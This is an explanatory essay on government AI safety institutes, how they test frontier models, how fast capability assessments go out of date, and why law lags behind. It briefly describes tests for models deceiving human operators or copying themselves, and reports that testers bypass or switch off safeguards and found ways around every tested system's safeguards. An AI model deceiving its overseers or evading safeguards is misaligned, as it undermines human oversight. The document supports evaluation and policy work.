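# Government AI safety institutes: continuous testing of AI models and the slower pace of law

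## What AI safety institutes are and why lawmakers find AI hard to keep up with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advises on their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom announced the first in late October 2023, and the United States followed in November. By the summer of 2026, nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. The UK and US have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, but staff still test models, sometimes before public release, to find out what they can do and how easily somebody could use them to cause harm.

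Governments wanted AI safety institutes partly because legislation is slow. AI companies release more capable models several times a year, while a law can take years to pass and may not be revised for years after that. An institute can revise its judgements within weeks, but it generally cannot require anyone to act on them. Much of the debate about these institutes concerns this trade-off between speed and legal power.

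### What an institute does

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the template for such bodies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The department included research because it doubted that testing would be enough, and warned that evaluations may have built-in limits as a way of assessing risk. It also thought a government body could act as a go-between for rival developers, since competition law and worries about intellectual property restrict what they can tell one another.

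*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and sorted their work slightly differently, into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation as part of all three. The emphasis varied a lot by country. By then, only the British institute had published substantial work on actual tests. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to adopt tests that others had devised.

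An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. For example, testers might put a model on an isolated computer network with planted weaknesses, ask it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. The score measures the model's capability but not its risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world. The same model poses less risk when only six engineers can use it in a secure room than when it is open to any paying customer. Risk also depends on whether the model's safeguards hold (the refusal training and filters that stop it from giving harmful help) and whether defenders use it to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

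A threshold connects a score to a response. In the break-in test, a company might promise that if the model succeeds more than half the time, it will delay the release until its safeguards have withstood another round of attacks. Araujo and colleagues saw the practical promise of evaluations in tests whose results lead to actions decided in advance. Lawmakers often base thresholds on computing power or revenue instead, which are easier to measure than a model's abilities but less closely related to the risks that concern people.

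The models in question are "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 defined them as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", so the models covered change over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when the summit met, was a frontier model then but has long since stopped being one. This is easy for a testing body to handle, because it can turn to the next model, but awkward for lawmakers, who have to define in advance whom a statute binds.

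The British plan named four areas for early tests. Testers would examine whether a model could help malicious people, such as with cyber-crime or with biological and chemical weapons; how it could affect society, including through bias and manipulation; whether its safeguards withstand attack; and whether it had abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or bear responsibility for decisions to release one.

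### Regulators, standards bodies and auditors

That disclaimer distinguishes an institute from a regulator. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data, and sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. An AI safety institute tests models and sometimes publishes the results, but it doesn't set binding standards. Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of regulatory power had helped the early institutes by keeping them small, expert, and out of the politics that surround a large industry. People still disagree about whether the institutes should gain that power.

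The line between an institute and a standards body is less clear. A standards body writes agreed methods, which are often voluntary for firms, and it may never examine a particular product. The American institute is part of a standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and both writes standards and tests models. Because of this overlap, some critics have complained that the institutes duplicate existing organisations.

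Private auditors test particular models, and some do it very well, but they work on terms they negotiate with the company under test. In September 2026 more than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories asked that no frontier company own or govern an evaluator, that evaluators have no other significant business with such companies, that no payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators keep full editorial control. A government institute ought to meet the conditions on ownership and payment automatically. The British department also argued that only governments can test for some dangers to national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. But a government institute may not have full editorial control, as the American institute's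 experience in 2026 suggests.

### From "safety" to "security" and "super intelligence"

The British government started a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute. A week later, during the Bletchley summit, the science secretary, Donelan (2023), described it to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* as the taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure". In a statement attached to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the British institute and a new American one would work "in lockstep".

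Others followed within a year. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing centre. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or similar body in October 2024, and the funding figures they collected indicate how uneven the group was.

| Jurisdiction | Body in October 2024 | Main activities | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
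| United States | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | Unclear |
| European Union | AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million |
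| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attack and crime over bias and effects on democracy, which the 2023 plan had also covered. AISI now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took on AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, so it is now responsible for both testing AI and getting it into use.

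The American changes went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced at President Trump's direction that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of the old institute's consortium of outside organisations and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption.

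In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies were following the order unevenly three months later. CAISI complied and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although its web page still lists older work under the old abbreviation.

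NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that show the shift in emphasis better than the centre's name does. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control and harm to society are not among them. The centre is also to examine adversaries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence, and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, two duties that would have looked odd in the British plan of 2023. CAISI still has a testing role, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading the government's unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

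It is unclear how much of that work the public will see. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the administration had also asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre prominence and money.

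CAISI and NIST still make some of their work public. CAISI's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, some days after the first accounts of a halt. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. Both are much less sensitive than a verdict on an American model.

The funding gap between CAISI and AISI has since widened. CAISI still has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of AISI's budget. That would put AISI's budget at around $80 million a year. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded £100 million for the whole period to 2030, a much lower annual rate.

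### The international network

The institutes formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The new name also dropped the word "safety".

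Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is notably absent. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether the projects on the network's website were its own.

The network has no authority over its members or companies, but it develops methods for testing AI models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that members had met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which covers how to choose a test, make results from different testers comparable, and draw out a model's full ability. Members also published their own views on open questions. The Canadian institute argued for openness about a test's aims and methods, but secrecy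 about details that would help an attacker. The French institute advised testers with little time to ask first which decision a result could change.

The European AI Office, the EU's member of the network of AI safety institutes, is also a regulator. Like other institutes, it has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and sends staff to the network's meetings, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. It can therefore use legal powers to follow up a poor test result, whereas a poor result from the British or American institute formally leads only to a discussion with the company.

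### Why law runs late

The problem these institutes are meant to ease is older than AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology's course when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

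One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the first years of motoring, a British royal commission thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. This was reasonable at the time, because people could see the dust, and nobody could have predicted the later harms with enough confidence to justify restrictions. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were mistaken, rather than giving up on control.

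The dilemma's claim that leverage declines over time describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. Governments began to take lead out of petrol in the 1970s, half a century after refiners had started adding it. But with an open-weight AI model, most of the leverage disappears in a day, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies. GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model, so it could not be recalled whatever CAISI found in it.

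Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, emphasized speed. In a 2011 collection of essays on what he and his co-editors called the "pacing problem", he described a widening gap between technology and law, with two causes. Many laws assume a fixed picture of the technology they govern, so they become outdated as it changes, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to act. His concern differs from Collingridge's and is in one way more pessimistic, since even perfect knowledge of a danger would not help a parliament that needs four years to pass a bill about it. Many laws never mention technology, however, and fraud is illegal whether the swindler writes his own letters or has a model write them. The pacing problem is worst for rules that must describe the technology in some detail, for example to settle which models a duty covers, and most rules about frontier AI are of this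 kind.

Lawmakers' difficulty in keeping up with AI is usually called the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a series that the governments at Bletchley called for. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than a hundred other experts, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. As the law firm Wiggin summarises the dilemma, the technology moves fast while evidence about new risks, and about what reduces them, arrives slowly. Policymakers can act on thin evidence and perhaps hold back useful innovation, or they can wait for better evidence and intervene too late. Acting early may also entrench measures that do not work.

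Collingridge's dilemma does not settle whether it is worse to act too early or too late. People who expect modest, repairable harms will want to wait, while people who think a single failure could be catastrophic will not, even if they agree on all the present facts. The dilemma also treats the supply of evidence as more or less fixed, an assumption that safety institutes challenge. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents the British, American and Singaporean institutes as a direct response to the dilemma: if early control fails for lack of knowledge, a government can pay people to produce that knowledge sooner.

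Testing is a good answer to the first half of the dilemma. A break-in test can reveal an ability before any criminal has used it, whereas accident statistics exist only after the accidents. The British department had something like this in mind when it gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". But early tests mostly show what a model can do, and somebody still has to judge how much risk follows from it. Testing also doesn't solve Marchant's problem, because a parliament that learns of a danger two years sooner benefits only if it uses that time to act.

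## How quickly a risk assessment goes out of date

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 overview of its first two years of testing, described models that were improving fast at hacking but still struggled to get through several stages of a simulated network in a row. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a better-defended network in every completed run.

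The exercises differed, so the comparison is loose, but the earlier finding clearly stopped being a good guide within months. AISI had warned readers to treat its overview as a snapshot, not a forecast. How much an outdated assessment matters depends on how quickly models change and how long a government takes to respond to what it learns.

### Eight months and 3.6 months

Researchers often express the speed of AI progress as a doubling time, the time it takes some measure of capability to double. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks. Its staff used expert estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person, then worked out the length of task that models could complete without human help at a 50% success rate. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months "an estimated upper bound", so the true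 doubling time may have been shorter. AISI wrote in its summary that performance was doubling every eight months in some areas, but the figure is based only on hacking tasks and doesn't measure AI progress in general.

The faster figure comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and devised the method AISI used. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Their tasks are mostly software engineering. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. A 27-fold rise in 20 months is equivalent to doubling every 4.2 months, which is close to the reported 3.6 given that the tasks changed in between.

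METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets such a number. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

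where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "time horizon", the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours. It isn't how long the model works, which is usually much less. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. An agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

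METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not rule out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time. The data are weakest for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

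The two headline figures cover different tasks and different periods, so they don't show that progress doubled in speed within a year. A better comparison is with METR's own earlier trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that does suggest an acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found faster progress on three measures, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. An assessment of hacking ability may go out of date much faster than one of, say, persuasion.

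### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Member states and the Parliament added these duties during the negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

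Very little applied on that day. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties with fines only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed on December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, the protections for job applicants will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

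California was quicker, though its law requires less. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of their use. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and that summer added duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced and about 23 months after the introduction of SB 1047.

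These delays are partly deliberate, because legislators consult the people a law will bind and companies need time to comply. Measuring from the first formal proposal also understates how long lawmaking takes, since years of study usually come before it.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a measure doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months contains L/d doublings. The measure therefore grows by a factor of

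2^(L/d)

The table applies this to the delays in Europe and California, at AISI's doubling time and at METR's.

| Delay | Months (L) | Growth at d = 8 | Growth at d = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's effect | 23 | 7-fold | 84-fold |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 29-fold | 1,800-fold |
| AI Act, proposal to general-purpose duties | 51 | 83-fold | 18,000-fold |
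| AI Act, proposal to enforcement of those duties | 63 | 235-fold | 185,000-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, which is why the numbers in the last column get so large. For the same reason, a modest error in *d* affects the result more than anything else over a long delay.

The calculation shows only that any description of AI ability legislators write into a bill today will probably be useless by the time a law on the European timetable applies. The larger numbers are not forecasts. If the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 grew 1,800-fold, models would complete tasks that take a person about 49,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. Nobody could build a test that long or pay a person to take it. The AI Act's drafters also faced less growth than that. At the seven-month trend METR recorded for the period, task length grew almost 50-fold between the proposal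 and entry into force.

The same reasoning works for assessments. Suppose an institute issues one every *T* months, and each takes *D* months from testing to publication. On the day of publication the evidence is already *D* months old. It goes on ageing until the next assessment appears, when it is D + T months old, so its average age over the cycle is

D + T/2

For a yearly review, two months is a reasonable value for *D*, since AISI's December 2025 overview covered models released up to October. For a review at each release, the interval might be about two and a half months, which is how long after Claude Opus 4.5 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so *D* could be about half a month at best.

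| | Yearly review (T = 12, D = 2) | Review at each release (T = 2.5, D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the evidence | 8 months | 1.75 months |
| Growth over that time, d = 8 | 2.0-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Growth over that time, d = 3.6 | 4.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Greatest age of the evidence | 14 months | 3 months |
| Growth over that time, d = 8 | 3.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Growth over that time, d = 3.6 | 15-fold | 1.8-fold |

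The comparison makes the quick review look better than it is, because a full risk assessment involves much more than a single test. But the formula also understates how current a quick review can be, because public capability rises in steps, when a company releases a model, and hardly changes in between. A review tied to releases is therefore out of date mainly during the *D* months after each one, and perhaps not even then if the institute tested the model before its release. A yearly review can miss four or five of these steps in a row.

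### Why risk does not double with the score

Task length is an uneven scale even as a measure of ability, so 29-fold growth does not mean that models are 29 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to half an hour was much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from progress within the two-to-30-minute range.

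The tests are also tidier than real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse when the work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), who thinks the gap is enormous, compared a projection from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on AI's use inside the companies. For 1 September 2026, the projection gave models an 80% chance of completing tasks of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam accepts that the index behind the projection may be the wrong measure. The companies' work may also include tasks that no model could have done. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of two orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to treat benchmark hours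 as hours of ordinary office work. The gap is weaker evidence about hacking, because an intruder usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, can easily retry, and needs to succeed only once.

Harm also tends to increase in jumps. A ten-stage attack does little damage while every model fails at the ninth stage, however much the models improve at the first eight. Then a small further improvement lets a model complete the attack. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A network's owner could not have worked out which release to worry about from a smooth curve of task lengths.

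Finally, risk can change while the best score stays the same. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released about five months later, both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost about $12.50 with Claude and 28 cents with DeepSeek, so a criminal could buy about 45 times as much of the same hacking ability for the same money. Risk can also fall, because a software patch can quickly remove the danger behind a high score. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what a customer could get them to do.

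### Events that reopen an assessment

A dynamic risk assessment begins like any other. Analysts describe a route to harm, such as a gang using a model to break into hospital networks, and collect evidence on each step. They write down the assumptions their estimate depends on, which might be that no available model can complete the whole attack, that experts need many hours to defeat the safeguards, and that police know of no gang that is trying. The process is dynamic because the analysts also list the events that would undermine each assumption, and reopen the assessment when one happens.

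A risk assessment goes out of date most obviously when a new model comes out, and that model needn't come from a leading company. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI brought out Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British and American institutes tested it together and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot had announced that it would release the model's weights at the end of the month, so the institutes published just before anybody could download it.

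Releasing a model's weights is a separate event for risk assessment because, although the model's abilities stay the same, assessors can no longer assume that somebody can monitor its users or withdraw it.

An assessment of an existing model can go out of date even when nobody has released anything new, if people find better ways to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). AISI's staff once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up needed about 13% as much computing, measured in text processed, as the basic one to reach a 25% success rate. Outsiders make similar improvements all the time without telling the government.

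An incident is stronger evidence than a test score because it shows what people really do with a model, but it comes only after someone has been harmed. If investigators find that a model carried out most of a ransomware attack, analysts have to revise their estimate of how much skill an attacker needs. New intelligence about attackers can prompt a similar revision before any harm occurs. A model that could help to make a pathogen is a bigger worry once police learn that a group with a laboratory is trying to make one.

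An institute can't revise the whole assessment alone, because different people hold this evidence. Its technical staff can repeat the tests. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with AISI to monitor threats, and they are better placed to judge who the attackers are and how well British networks would hold up. Companies know how customers use their models. Ministers decide what to do with a revised assessment, as do regulators where they have the powers.

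If a new model affects only a risk assessment's assumption about hacking ability, the institute can rerun the hacking tests without repeating the biology tests. It has to be selective anyway, because even a well-regarded testing organisation cannot cover every release. In 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its public page as recent models without a time horizon, citing its limited capacity.

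### Setting an alarm level

An institute needs to set its warning threshold below the dangerous level, because waiting until a model reaches that level leaves no time to respond. How far below depends on how often staff check, how long a response takes, and how fast the measured level is rising.

Suppose staff check every *C* months and the government needs *A* months to act. In the worst case a model passes the alarm level the day after a check. Staff find out *C* months later, and the response is ready *A* months after that. Over the whole period the measure has grown by 2^((C + A)/d). For the response to be ready in time, the alarm must be no higher than

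danger level / 2^((C + A)/d)

If checks are three months apart and acting on a result takes another three months, the measure can grow for up to six months before the response is in place. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in that time, so the alarm has to be set at about 31% of the danger level. If it doubles every eight months, it grows only 1.7-fold, and the alarm can be set at 59%.

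If officials set the danger point at a model that can reliably carry out 20-hour attacks like The Last Ones, the alarm would go off at a horizon of about six hours under the faster trend and about twelve under the slower one. Those figures assume perfect measurement. If the measured horizon could be too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a cautious official would have to lower the six-hour alarm to less than three. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Cotra describes a jump from a horizon of about five hours with Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Opus 4.6. That is a 2.4-fold rise in two and a half months, compared with the 1.6-fold rise that even the faster trend would have predicted.

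An alarm set very low can go off too early. If a government plans for a doubling time of 3.6 months and the real one is eight, an alarm at 31% goes off about 13 months before the danger arrives. Restrictions imposed at that point would block a year of useful work for no benefit, and after a few such alarms officials would start to ignore them. The first response ought therefore to be limited and reversible, such as closer testing or a private warning to the operators of vulnerable networks. More disruptive measures ought to wait for a second alarm set at a higher level.

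A government can also set its alarm closer to the danger level if it checks more often and acts sooner. With monthly checks and one month to act, it could set the alarm at 68% of the danger level, even at the faster rate. Spending money on a faster response may be worth more than spending it on a better forecast.

### The open-weight gap as a deadline

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so defenders have limited time to respond to a dangerous ability. They can prepare after a closed model gains the ability and before an open-weight model matches it, a period AISI has called the "adaptation buffer".

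In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. AISI compared each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gave more weight to the short tasks because it had many more of them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

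Two later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate could not show whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring 2026. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model did about as well as a closed model from June.

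With a deadline of four to seven months, a yearly review is too slow. Its evidence is eight months old on average, so for much of the year it would describe abilities that anyone could already download. Checking every three months and allowing three months to act may take six months in total, which meets a seven-month deadline but not a four-month one. If an institute tests each important model on release and has a result within two weeks, three and a half to six and a half months remain for the response. Testing before release adds to this the time between the test and the launch. Even SB 53, a fast law by most standards, took nearly a year, which is longer than the deadline.

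The gap doesn't guarantee five months of safety. The safeguards on closed models would have to hold in the meantime, and by December 2025 AISI had found ways around those of every system it had tested. Defenders also benefit only if they use the time. A hospital that doesn't hear about a weakness, or has nobody to fix it, gains nothing from the extra five months.

### The argument for dynamic assessment

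The case for revising assessments when the evidence changes, instead of on fixed dates, starts from the claim that dangerous abilities can change a great deal within months. The usual objection is that exponential growth in task length could slow when developers run short of computing power or useful training problems, and a government that had planned around a doubling time of 3.6 months would have overestimated the pace. But growth could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an estimate by METR that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up.

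Uncertainty about the trend supports frequent assessment, because a fixed schedule relies on a guess about it and regular testing shows when that guess is wrong. But it is a problem for alarm levels, which depend directly on the doubling time and need revising whenever that estimate changes.

An institute can also overreact. If it revises its judgement after every noisy measurement, it could end up further from the truth than if it had waited for a second result. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, because of an estimate for Opus 4.6 with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's figure was 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast looks rather good.

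Supporters of dynamic assessment also assume that an old assessment leads to worse decisions. This assumption works best for decisions that depend on what the newest models can do, such as whether to restrict access to one of them or how urgently to warn hospitals. For many AI harms, the case for acting never rested on a measurement of the frontier. Legislators don't need this month's benchmark to forbid fake sexual images of real people, or to stop employers from using a biased system to reject applicants. The same is true of some rules about frontier AI. A duty to report serious incidents, or protection for an employee who reveals a danger, makes as much sense at a horizon of one hour as at a thousand. Waiting for better evidence before adopting such measures would only delay them.

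Developers release models when they are ready, and incidents are unpredictable, so a review on a fixed date will often come just before an important release or incident. But a fixed date lets everyone see when a government has missed it, an advantage that supporters of event-driven reviews tend to overlook. If reviews happen only in response to events, somebody has to decide which events are important enough, and an institute that is under political pressure or short of staff can decide that none are. The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing on leading models shows that this is a practical worry. The obvious remedy is to combine the two approaches, with a public minimum of, say, one assessment every six months and additional ones when something happens.

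The last assumption is that somebody will act on the revised judgement. A newer assessment makes little difference if a ministry always takes two years to respond. But a ministry that responds immediately to every revision burdens the people it regulates. A company that has spent a year preparing for one set of requirements does not want another set a few months later, and small firms without a compliance department suffer most. The British government says it prefers regulators who respond flexibly to new AI abilities over rigid, general rules. This approach keeps up with the technology but makes planning somewhat harder.

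Companies can plan more easily if the government updates its risk assessments often but seldom changes how it responds to them. If it sets risk thresholds and the responses to them in advance, companies can plan around these for years, even though nobody knows which model will reach a threshold first.

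## How institutes get access to models, and how they can lose it

An institute can reassess risk at each release only if the company lets it use the new model, preferably some weeks before launch. The British and American institutes rely on companies to do this voluntarily. That worked fairly well until September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The EU can legally demand access, but had barely begun to do so by the end of the year.

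### What testers need

Testers need at least an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send tasks to the model and collect its answers. An API is enough for many tests, but the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can usually record what testers ask. An institute that has used secret material to write questions about weapons may not want to send them. A leaked question also loses its value as a test, because a developer can train the next model on it. Companies also limit how heavily each customer can use a model. An office worker might never notice the limit, but it might cause a test to fail if the model has to work for hours on a simulated network.

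An institute that holds the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own machines avoids both problems. Its staff can also train the model further or examine its internal workings, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. But the institute then has to guard the weights against thieves and foreign governments.

Testers also need a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If the public version refuses to plan a cyber-attack, they learn about its safeguards but not whether the model could have planned the attack. They can try to bypass the safeguards, but this takes time, and the method they use may make the model perform worse. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none.

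AISI's staff spent two weeks drawing out one model's hacking ability, and METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. Together, that is roughly three to four weeks, not counting the time to write up the results or fix any faults. Testers who get only one week have to skip most of the preparation and will probably underestimate the model. If they get no time before release, they can still warn people, but the company can't fix problems before customers and criminals start using the model.

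Developers can shorten the work by telling testers which settings bring out the model's best performance, what the company's own tests found, and how the safeguards work. For example, a separate filter may block dangerous answers that the model produces. Testers who don't know about the filter may think the model doesn't produce those answers, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

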